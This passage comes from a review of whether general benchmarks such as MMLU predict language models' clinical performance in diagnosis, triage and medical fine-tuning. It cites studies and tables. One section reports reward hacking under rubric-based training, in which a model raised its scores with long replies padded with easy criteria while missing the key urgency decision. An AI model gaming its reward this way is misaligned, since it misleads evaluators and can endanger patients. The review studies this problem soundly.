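The two exam sets correlate with each other at only 0.64, about as well as either does with most of the clinical tasks. Diagnosis scores predict treatment scores no better, with a rho of 0.63, so a department can't assume that the model with the best diagnoses will also give the best treatment advice.

The rankings on the four clinical tasks are more similar at the top. GPT-5 and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first three places on every task. Two of these models also ranked in the top three on the Exams set, but the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 ranked seventh.

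These results come from textbook psychiatry cases, which are tidier than real ones. Models may have seen some of the books in training, which could raise exam and case scores together. The grader was a Llama model, and a closely related Llama model was among the 15 tested. Fouda and colleagues also warn that the books mostly reflect Western, particularly American, practice, so a model that ranks well on these cases may not rank as well in a clinic elsewhere.

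## Whether general ability predicts triage decisions

The evidence on triage is less direct than that on diagnosis and treatment. Kim and Yoon's correlation of 0.48 for emergency and critical care comes from only eight tasks, and the larger triage studies did not test MMLU. They compare triage accuracy with a model's size, price or release date, or report which models performed best. Stronger models do better in some of these studies, but changing the prompt can remove their advantage.

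### What triage requires besides medical knowledge

A triage decision depends on how likely the patient is to come to harm and on how much risk the service will accept. Suppose a service considers missing an emergency 19 times as bad as sending someone to the emergency department needlessly. If p is the probability that a case is an emergency, sending the patient is the better choice when

19 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

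which is true whenever p is above 5%. If missing an emergency were only four times as bad, the threshold would be 20%. Two models could both put p at 10% and still give opposite advice because they apply different thresholds.

Medical knowledge helps a model estimate p, but the threshold is a policy choice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that no stage of training requires a model to represent that some errors do more harm than others, and that benchmarks with complete case descriptions and a single best answer don't test whether it does.

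Triage protocols also change over time and vary between hospitals, and staff often learn them on the job, as Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen a particular hospital's protocol in training. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,000 emergency department records and on teaching cases from the handbook of the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level urgency scale. GPT-4o's weighted kappa, the measure of agreement used in the cardiology study, was 0.92 on the handbook cases but 0.56 on the hospital records.

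Adding 40 similar past cases to the prompt raised the figure for the hospital records to 0.65, while asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.39. The hospital labels were nurses' first assessments and may contain mistakes, which probably explains part of the gap between the handbook and hospital results.

Triage staff also have to make decisions before they have all the information. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, had models judge urgency at several points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient. The best model reached a weighted kappa of 0.295, compared with 0.887 to 0.929 for three clinicians. Every model did better with completed records, which most triage benchmarks use.

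### Stating the triage rules in the prompt

In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, Roberts (2026) tested whether clearer instructions change which models do well. A rheumatologist wrote 20 referral letters like those Australian general practitioners send, for problems ranging from threatened blindness to osteoarthritis. Four rheumatologists independently assigned each letter to a category: emergency (within a day), hyper-urgent (a week), urgent (a month), semi-urgent (three months) or routine (a year). They then agreed on a reference answer for each letter, but accepted either of two neighboring categories for eight of them.

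Each of 23 models triaged every referral three times, and a referral counted as correct if at least two of the model's three answers matched the reference. They included large, recent models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and small, cheap ones, such as GPT-5.4 nano.

Roberts ran the whole experiment with two prompts. The simple one listed the categories and asked for the longest safe wait. The advanced one also told the model to reason step by step, to ignore pain and psychological or social effects, and to focus on the risk of death or organ damage. It gave examples for four of the five categories, such as giant cell arteritis with threatened vision as an emergency and fibromyalgia as routine.

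| | Simple prompt | Advanced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of accuracy with model size | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Rank correlation of accuracy with cost | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Variance in accuracy between models | 0.014 | 0.003 |

With the simple prompt, larger and more expensive models were more accurate. With the advanced prompt, the weaker models caught up, and the variance between models fell 5.3-fold. Roberts interprets this to mean that a model with minimal instructions has to supply the triage policy as well as the clinical reasoning, which larger models do better. Once the prompt states the policy, a small model can do the task. The result resembles the one in cardiology, where an external risk calculator brought the weakest model almost level with the best.

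Roberts did not test MMLU, so model size and cost serve here as imperfect substitutes for general ability. Developers don't disclose the size of many commercial models, so some sizes are estimates, and prices partly reflect business decisions. MMLU scores might have predicted accuracy better than either size or cost.

The smaller variance in accuracy also weakens the correlation by itself, much as range restriction does. The standard deviation of the models' accuracy fell from about 12 points with the simple prompt to 5.5 with the advanced one, and each of the 20 referrals is worth 5 points. If chance contributes a variance of 0.002 under both prompts, the reliability of the accuracy scores falls from 0.012/0.014, or 0.86, to 0.001/0.003, or 0.33. The observed correlation with size would then fall from 0.42 to about 0.26, even if the true relationship were unchanged.

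The actual correlation was −0.05, but with 23 models its 95% interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.37, which includes 0.26. A rough test that treats the two correlations as independent gives p ≈ 0.12 for their difference. Size may therefore still matter a little when the prompt states the rules. The evidence for the fall in variance is stronger (p = 0.01), and the fall matters more to a department because it means the choice of model makes less difference.

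The examples in the advanced prompt may have made the task easier than real triage, because 17 of the 20 referrals shared a broad diagnostic concept with an example. Roberts notes that matching a case to its closest example would have given the wrong category in five of these, so matching was not a reliable shortcut. But it would probably have worked in most of the other twelve. The study also can't show which part of the prompt helped, because it introduced the rules, the examples and the step-by-step reasoning together.

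The best models matched the reference on 18 of the 20 referrals. Even with the advanced prompt, some models still under-triaged referrals, including some that otherwise did well, so models with similar accuracy may not be equally safe.

### Real emergency patients and rare diseases

The largest study, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), compared seven models' triage decisions with those physicians had made for real patients during 39,375 visits to a Greek university hospital. The models received each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs when staff had recorded them. The researchers prompted the models to apply the Emergency Severity Index but did not explain its rules. The last column of the table shows how many levels more urgent each model's ratings were, on average, than the physicians' ratings.

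| Model | Weighted kappa for urgency | Exact agreement | Average shift toward urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 |

This ranking does not match the models' exam ability. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 71 models Luo and colleagues tested on medical questions, ahead of DeepSeek V3.1, but both versions of GPT-5 rank far below DeepSeek on triage. Sampling variation can't explain the gap, because each kappa has a margin of error of only about 0.01.

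A different threshold for urgency may explain the low scores of Qwen and Grok, which rated patients as much more urgent than the physicians did. It doesn't explain GPT-5's scores, because both versions' ratings were close to the physicians' on average but differed on individual patients.

The models also chose one of 15 destinations for each patient and predicted whether the patient would need admission. Kappa for destination was 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek, 0.60 for Gemini, 0.58 for Grok, 0.42 for GPT-5 Thinking and 0.23 for GPT-5 Instant. The rank correlation between urgency and destination scores across these six models is 0.83, so models that did well on one task tended to do well on the other. Even Claude Sonnet 4, the best at choosing destinations, recognized ophthalmology and pediatric patients well but often missed those who belonged in the shock room, which is assigned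 by severity.

For admission, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest kappa, about 0.46, followed by Gemini and DeepSeek at about 0.37. GPT-5 Instant scored below 0.10, little better than guessing. It identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted and wrongly admitted about 15% of the others. Such a poor result from a capable model may reflect how it handled the instructions or the spreadsheet-style output more than its medical knowledge. A strong general model can therefore do badly at triage in a particular setup, but the study's seven models are too few to establish how often this happens.

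Another kind of triage is choosing which specialist should see the patient first. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, gave 14 models 629 rare-disease cases and a list of 30 specialties to choose from. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 71%. Two strong general models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, came first and second. But Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, scored 69%, ahead of Llama 3.1 405B at 67%.

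The three models that Song and colleagues classed as thinking (reasoning) models averaged 58%, compared with 68% for the rest. One of the three, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B, scored 44%. Without it, the average rises to about 65.5% and the gap shrinks from nearly 10 points to about 2. The comparison group also included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which normally reason before they answer.

The matched pairs are better evidence. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B beat its thinking version by 26 points, and the ordinary version of the larger Qwen3-235B beat its thinking version by 3. Song and colleagues suggest that when a model doesn't know enough about a disease, longer reasoning can compound an early mistake. A model's strength on reasoning benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on this task.

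Some smaller studies do find that stronger models score higher. *IyàwóBench* (2026) is a set of 200 vignettes about fever in Nigerian primary care. Accuracy was 39% for Llama 3.1 8B, 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, 59.5% for the newer Llama 4 Scout and 67.5% for Claude Sonnet. The researchers attribute part of Claude's lead to prompting that included World Health Organization guidance.

Results for recent models are mixed. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave the reference level of urgency in 77% of its replies to respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 71% and Grok 4.1 in 63%. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* compared six models and found that Qwen had the highest accuracy, but no difference in accuracy was statistically significant after correction for multiple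 comparisons.

### Asking for missing information

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 123 cases in which the patient's information arrives in up to three stages, for a total of 269 decisions. At each stage, the correct action is to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a non-urgent visit or urgent care. For example, the right response to a patient who says only "I feel dizzy" may be a question. The models replied in free text, and GPT-5.5 classified the advice in each reply.

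The main measure is macro-F1. For each action, precision is the share of the model's recommendations of that action that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases needing that action in which the model recommends it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four actions, so each action counts equally, however common it is. A model that always recommended a non-urgent visit would be right in 95 of the 269 decisions, an accuracy of 35%. Its F1 would be 52% for that action and zero for the other three, so its macro-F1 would be 13%.

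Hua and colleagues first gave the models only the patient's words, then added a short instruction to be brief and safe, state the next action, and ask questions only when necessary. The last column of the table gives accuracy with this instruction on the 62 publicly released test cases, measured at the final stage, when the patient has given all the information.

| Model | Macro-F1, no instruction | Macro-F1, short instruction | Accuracy at the final stage |
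|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5 | 63.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.2 | 60.5 | 79.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.7 | 58.8 | 85.5 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 44.7 | 56.8 | 83.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.1 | 56.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.1 | 51.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 | 80.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 31.2 | 50.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.4 | 49.6 | 72.6 |
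| Gemini Pro | 34.6 | 46.9 | 33.9 |

The models' order does not follow general ability. With the short instruction, Claude Haiku scored higher than the more capable Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 Mini slightly higher than GPT-5.5, and Gemini Flash Lite higher than Gemini Pro. Without the instruction, the larger model was ahead in the Claude and GPT pairs. The rankings with and without the instruction are almost uncorrelated (the rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.05), so no single benchmark score could predict both well.

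Many of the differences between models are too small to rank them reliably. On the public cases, the 95% interval for Claude Haiku's macro-F1 with the instruction is about 53 to 72. A limit of roughly 225 words per reply also hurt some models more than others. Hua and colleagues judged that 29% of HuatuoGPT-o1's replies and 11% of Gemini Pro's understated the urgency and were apparently cut off, so a longer limit might have corrected some of them.

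The models' main weakness was failing to ask for missing information. When a question was the right response, they asked one without recommending care in only 19.0% of decisions, or 33.5% with the instruction. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent visit instead. The scoring rule somewhat exaggerates this failure, because a reply that both asked a question and recommended a visit counted as recommending the visit. But with the instruction, average accuracy on the public cases was 58% across all stages and 74% at the final stage, which suggests that incomplete cases were harder for the models.

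*PSEBench* (2026) tests how well models triage reports of patient safety incidents, rather than patients, and the newest and most capable models ranked highest. As models became smaller, their ability to seek missing information declined much faster than the accuracy of their verdicts. General ability may therefore help a model notice missing information when it has to apply a written policy, although CARE-Bench shows no such advantage in conversations with patients.

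### Emergencies and the format of the answer

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives the public advice on symptoms. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a friend's reassurance. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency, with high agreement (kappa = 0.90). In vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health was right 93% of the time when the patient needed to see a doctor within weeks. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the cases suitable for care at home.

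The 52% is 33 of 64 responses to only four vignettes about two conditions. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, for the other five. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Some of its replies to the asthma case correctly described rising carbon dioxide as an early warning sign and then advised waiting 24 to 48 hours. An exam question about that sign might not have revealed this failure to apply relevant knowledge.

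Since the study tested one product, it can't show whether stronger models do better. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models the original version of each vignette. The models scored between 80.8% and 85.8%, while ChatGPT Health, which runs on the small GPT-5 mini, had scored 80.0% on the same 60 vignettes. That is too few vignettes to rank models whose scores are this close.

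The answer format made a large difference in some cases. On an asthma vignette that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could answer freely. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time in both formats. On the 60 original vignettes, however, Claude Opus had the highest score with the original prompt, which required a letter, and the second lowest when the models answered patient-style messages in free text. Any model's rank may therefore depend partly on how the question is posed and answered.

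Triage accuracy can also depend on how the case is worded. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, found that GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than physicians on a set of triage decisions (91.7% against 90.5%). When the researchers rewrote the patient's description in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points. MedGemma had the lowest accuracy of the five models on the original descriptions but never lost more than 4 points when they were reworded.

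Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) provide the longest comparison over time in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*. They tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 cases that real people had described online and found that newer models were no more accurate overall. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45%, and the much newer GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched on, scored 52%. All but one of GPT-5.2's 217 errors were over-triage.

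Those errors seem to come more from caution than from a lack of knowledge, and a service mainly concerned with not missing emergencies might accept them. The study can't show whether newer models are safer in emergencies, because only two of the 45 cases were emergencies and nearly all the models got both right every time. But most of the cases called for a routine visit or self-care, and newer models with higher scores on general tests were no better at recognizing those.

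### Whether disagreement among clinicians explains the weak link

A defender of general benchmarks could reply that no test can predict how well a model will match an unreliable answer key. In Roberts's study, all four rheumatologists chose the same category for only half the referrals, and their overall agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.60). Roberts also cites an earlier study in which specialists changed the urgency of almost half of referrals after seeing the patient.

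Random errors in the answer key do limit how accurate a model can appear, but they don't put models in the wrong order on average. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong, and a model that gives a wrong answer happens to match a wrong reference a quarter of the time. A model whose true accuracy is a will have an expected score of

0.9 × a + 0.1 × 0.25 × (1 − a).

Models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% would score 72.5% and about 81%. The gap shrinks slightly, but the better model still scores higher. With only 20 referrals, chance could easily reverse that order, so the objection is partly valid for Roberts's study. It matters little for the Greek study, because random errors largely average out over more than 35,000 patients per model.

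Models also did poorly where clinicians agreed closely. In Srirag and colleagues' study, the three clinicians had kappas of about 0.9, while the best model reached 0.295 on the same conversations. The physicians in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study agreed just as closely, but ChatGPT Health under-triaged in half of its responses to the emergency vignettes.

Consistent differences in policy are harder to deal with because they don't average out over many cases. If a hospital's staff routinely let patients with joint pain wait longer than a model advises by default, the model will lose points on every such case. A less capable model whose defaults happen to match the hospital's would score higher. A department can reduce this problem by putting its own rules in the prompt before comparing models, and by counting under-triage and over-triage separately.

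## Training that raises clinical scores without raising general ones

The correlations between general and clinical scores all come from comparing different models, so they don't show how training a model to do better on MMLU affects its clinical performance, or the reverse. Larger models, for example, tend to do better on both kinds of test. That alone produces a correlation, even if training on MMLU questions wouldn't improve a model's diagnoses.

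In the one-factor formula, training can change general ability g, the part u that is peculiar to each test, or both. With λ for the loadings and Δ for a change:

change in MMLU score = λ₁Δg + Δu₁

change in clinical score = λ₂Δg + Δu₂

Training that raises only u₂ raises the clinical score without changing the MMLU score, even if the two scores are strongly correlated across existing models. That correlation depends on how much existing models differ in g and u, so it can't be used to predict which of these the next round of training will change.

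A more precise test compares a medical model with its base model, the general model it was built from. The two have the same size, design and original training data, so these can't explain any difference between them. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) argues that researchers must control for the base model to find out how one ability affects another.

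### KMed-31B and its base model

In November 2026, the South Korean company NAVER presented KMed-31B, a medical model small enough for hospitals to run on their own computers. Its base model is Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. The table compares the two when they answer without writing out their reasoning first. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations. In JAMA Clinical Challenge, models must identify the diagnosis or next step in published cases.

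| Test | Gemma-4-31B-IT | KMed-31B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, overall | 23.0 | 41.9 | +18.9 |
| – context seeking | 22.9 | 47.3 | +24.4 |
| – accuracy | 34.9 | 44.0 | +9.1 |
| – referring emergencies | 31.6 | 53.3 | +21.7 |
| – quality of communication | 73.0 | 69.8 | −3.2 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 75.9 | 76.1 | +0.2 |
| MedQA | 93.1 | 94.4 | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.1 | 85.9 | +0.8 |
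| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.9 | 88.2 | −2.7 |

The gain on MMLU-Pro is about 100 more correct answers out of 12,032, so a department that looked only at that score would see little difference between the two models.

NAVER also applied the training to Qwen3.8-27B, this time letting the model reason before it answered. Its HealthBench Hard score rose from 35.6 to 50.1 and its MMLU-Pro score from 85.2 to 86.1. The four models score within one point of one another on MMLU-Pro but range from 23 to 50 on HealthBench Hard. However, the Qwen model also gained more than eight points on GPQA Diamond, a general test of graduate-level science.

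The training had four steps:

1. Three copies of the base model practiced tasks with known answers: open-ended exam questions, multiple-choice questions, and diagnosis from case reports. A copy earned a reward when its answer matched the reference.
2. A fourth copy learned to handle consultations by imitating 50,000 replies from another language model. That model had instructions to ask about missing information and check the request for mistaken assumptions. The conversations were simulated, and many left out relevant details.
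3. The fourth copy then wrote its own replies to simulated conversations, and a language model judged them against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good reply.
4. A single model learned from all four copies, with the copy trained for each task guiding its replies word by word.

The consultation copy gained 23 points on HealthBench Hard. About a third of the gain came from imitation and the rest from practice with rubrics.

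### Clinical skill or the style a rubric rewards

HealthBench also scores replies against rubrics, so KMed-31B may partly have learned to satisfy rubric-based grading. Language models generated NAVER's training rubrics, which were not taken from HealthBench but rewarded similar behavior.

Some of the gain looks like clinical skill. Asking for missing information matters in practice, and most models in CARE-Bench did it poorly. Accuracy also improved, though much less than context seeking. But KMed-31B hardly improved on JAMA Clinical Challenge, while the Qwen version gained about three points. The base model may already have had much of the knowledge it needed and only had to learn when to use it. The instructions that NAVER used to generate the example replies also raised four other models' scores on HealthBench Professional without any training, much as better prompts helped small models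 with triage.

Longer replies explain part of the gain. They have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI devised a length adjustment. On HealthBench Hard, it subtracts 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies. KMed-31B's replies average about 4,100 characters, and its adjusted score is 25.3. Gemma's is 18.5, so the gain shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8. The adjusted gain isn't necessarily accurate, because the size of the penalty is a judgment and some of the extra text may be useful.

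Training on rubrics can also make replies worse while raising their scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with a reward that added up points for individual criteria. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a set of physicians' criteria that the training had not used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria concern whether the reply gets the main decision right, such as stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care. The model's MedQA score also fell, from 65.2 to 62.6.

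This happens because a model can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting easier ones. A reminder to drink water may earn as many points as a correct decision about urgency, and it is much easier to produce. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case. Shortening replies by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria unchanged, so length was not the whole problem.

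Grouping related criteria and giving credit only when a reply met every criterion in a group worked better. It raised the HealthBench score to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, though the latter was still well below the untrained model's score. A language model graded the replies on both measures, so clinicians' grades might show a smaller or larger decline.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict using judges from three developers. Judges preferred the trained model's replies when they had the rubric and the base model's when they didn't. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The outcome depends heavily on the reward. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a medical model trained to cover as many criteria as possible won 10.6% of comparisons with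 its base model when the judge had no rubric. A revised reward raised this to 68.0%.

NAVER avoided the simplest version of the problem by having the judge give each reply one overall rating in the main rubric stage. In a separate test with the reasoning version of the consultation copy, adding up criteria produced a higher HealthBench Hard score than overall ratings (56.2 against 50.5), but a far lower one after the length adjustment (3.8 against 31.9). Still, the published scores for KMed-31B come from an automatic grader, GPT-5-mini. They show that training changed the model's replies in ways that barely affect its MMLU-Pro score. To find out how much better the replies are for patients, clinicians would need to compare them with Gemma's without knowing which model wrote which.

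### Training for one specialty

Specialists have rated GastroGPT's answers against those of general models, a comparison that KMed-31B lacks. In *GastroGPT*, Simsek, Ucdal and colleagues (2025) describe building the system for gastroenterology from journals, guidelines, textbooks and 10,000 synthetic vignettes. Thirteen gastroenterologists rated its answers and those of three general models on ten simulated cases, without knowing which system had produced each answer. The article's results section gives average ratings out of 10 of 8.1 for GastroGPT, 5.2 for GPT-4, 5.7 for Bard and 7.0 for Claude. Its discussion gives different averages, 8.3 for GastroGPT and 5.6 to 7.8 for the general models.

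More than half of GastroGPT's lead over Claude comes from one task, gathering further history, on which it scored 8.4 and the general models about 2.9. On the other six tasks, GastroGPT averaged 8.0 and Claude 7.5. GastroGPT's interface has a function for generating further questions, so the system's design may explain this lead better than medical training. The system also searches for relevant information and uses prompts written for the specialty. Simsek and colleagues did not compare GastroGPT with its base model, so they could not separate these effects.

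GastroGPT's developers also wrote the test cases, and there were only ten, a limitation that adding expert raters does not fix. GastroGPT beat general models on this test, but the result is weak evidence that training on a specialty improves clinical work.

Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, tested the effect of specialty training more directly. They sorted exam questions by specialty into a dataset called S-MedQA, trained eight models separately on each of six specialties, and tested every trained version on all six. Llama 3.1 8B answered 65.5% correctly before training and between 69% and 73% after training on a single specialty. But its trained versions averaged 71.3% on the specialty they had trained on and 71.6% on the others. For instance, the model scored slightly higher on cardiology after training on neurology questions than after training on cardiology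 questions.

In about 70% of cases across the eight models, the best score in a specialty came from training on a different specialty. If the choice of specialty made no difference, this would happen about 83% of the time, because five of the six training sets come from other specialties. Matching the training to the test may therefore help a little. Each specialty had only 74 to 102 test questions, too few to measure small differences reliably. Training on all six specialties together gave Llama 3.1 its best average, 75.1%, though this also meant more training data. The older Llama 2 7B got worse after training on any single specialty.

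Yan and colleagues suggest that specialty training mostly shifts a model toward medicine in general. After training on one specialty, Llama 3.1 usually assigned higher probabilities to clinical terms from all six specialties. Training on three social science subjects from MMLU mostly lowered those probabilities. This is limited direct evidence that training on part of MMLU doesn't necessarily carry over to medicine, although it concerns the probability of clinical terms, not whether answers are correct. S-MedQA contains only multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether specialty training helps with real patients.

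### Medical models and their general counterparts

Medical training often fails to improve on the base model. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with their base models, using the best prompt for each. On questions about clinical notes, the medical model did significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7%, and tied in the rest. Most of the medical models were trained on research articles and exam questions, which differ greatly from a doctor's notes. These models are now old, and their training was simpler than KMed-31B's.

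Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. They had models answer 50 questions on prostate cancer using guideline excerpts. Each model then split its answer into single statements, checked them against the guidelines and rewrote those it judged false. A medically trained evaluator marked which statements were actually faulty.

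| General model and its medical counterpart | Faulty statements before checking | Share of faulty statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B → MedGemma 27B | 13% → 13% | 46% → 83% |
| Llama 3 70B → OpenBioLLM 70B | 20% → 21% | 61% → 33% |
| Qwen 3 32B → Qwen 3 Medical 32B | 14% → 15% | 56% → 55% |

None of the medical models made fewer errors in its first answer. MedGemma was much better than Gemma 3 at catching errors, OpenBioLLM was much worse than Llama 3, and the Qwen models were about equal. Vladika and colleagues conclude that medical models are not better in general. They suggest that reasoning before answering may have helped MedGemma, so its advantage may not come from medical knowledge.

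Medical training can also raise exam scores. *Tug of Watts* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's average on four sets of medical questions, including MMLU's medical subsets, from 74.7% to 81.0%. A department that checks the medical subsets would see that gain, but it doesn't establish that the model became better at clinical work. Very small models may not even gain medical knowledge. In *MedLLM* (2026), a model with about 0.1 billion parameters became much better at predicting medical text, but it scored only 27.9% on Indian medical entrance questions, where guessing would give 25%.

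Two models with almost the same MMLU-Pro score can therefore differ greatly after targeted training, and the medical one is not always better. A department considering a medical model should test it and its base model on the same cases. Using the same cases makes a small test more informative. Suppose, out of 100 cases, the medical model is right on 15 that the base model gets wrong, and wrong on 5 that the base model gets right. Its lead is then 10 points, with a standard error of about 4.4. If each model had answered a different set of 100 cases and scored 80% and 70%, the standard error would be about 6.1, and the same lead could easily be due to chance.

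## Whether benchmark scores still separate the strongest models

Most departments will choose among a few leading models, and rankings from different benchmarks match much less closely for those models than for models in general. Vals AI, an independent testing company, lists 95 models on its leaderboard *MedQA* (2026) and has also tested 81 of them on MMLU-Pro, the harder test from Wang and colleagues. The table shows Spearman's rho between the two sets of scores, with intervals from Fisher's method.

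| Models compared | Number | rho | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models with both scores | 81 | 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.87 |
| The ten with the highest MMLU-Pro scores | 10 | 0.60 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| The ten with the highest MedQA scores | 10 | 0.07 | −0.59 to 0.67 |

Range restriction, which also weakened the correlation in the invented five-model example, probably explains part of the drop. Suppose a test has a correlation of r with a clinical task across all models, and the standard deviation of test scores among the strong models is only a fraction u of the full one. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the expected correlation among the strong models is

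u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²).

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.32. The test is as good as before, but the models are more alike, so other factors account for a larger share of the differences in their clinical scores.

The other cause is that the test itself is saturated. The ten best MedQA scores all lie between 95.9% and 96.5%. Vals AI drew 2,000 questions from MedQA, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Chance could therefore produce almost any order among the ten. The 2024 model o1 still had the top MedQA score in April 2026, but it ranks 74th of 138 models on MMLU-Pro.

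Vals AI no longer runs either test on new models because, it says, almost all recent models score over 95% on MedQA. That is an exaggeration, since only 13 models on its list do.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, proposed a way to measure saturation. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divide it by its standard error to get R, and compute

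saturation index = e^(−R²).

The saturation index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. Its formula calculates the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n, which keeps very large tests from dominating the comparison. Applied to Vals AI's scores, the formula gives 0.99 for MedQA and 0.72 for MMLU-Pro, the latter just above the 0.7 threshold for high saturation.

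The result for MMLU-Pro depends on that adjustment. If all 12,032 questions count, the 2.2-point gap between first and fifth place is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the questions are not medical.

Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Requiring free-text answers did not seem to reduce saturation, and neither did keeping the questions private, although only four of the 60 were private. Tests like HealthBench, which use free-text answers, may therefore saturate too.

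### Current MMLU scores and faulty questions

A department may no longer find an MMLU score for the models it is considering. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) looked for published results in August 2026 and found no MMLU score for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max. On MMLU-Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's final list in September with 92.4%, and the next 14 models scored within 3.3 points of it.

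Some other developers still report MMLU scores. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 90.6%, slightly above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for human experts. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, it scored 11.2%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. An MMLU score of about 90% therefore no longer indicates a leading model.

Faulty questions also make the highest scores hard to interpret. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key, several correct options or unclear wording. A model that answered every sound question correctly and matched the key on a quarter of the faulty ones would score about 95%.

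That error rate implies about 900 faulty questions in the test set, while a one-point lead equals about 140. The order of two strong models can therefore depend on how they answer the faulty questions. A model that has memorized the wrong answers in the key would gain points for them.

### General models and clinical products on the same questions

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that answer clinicians' questions using medical literature. *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version in June 2026, with newer general models and a third stage.

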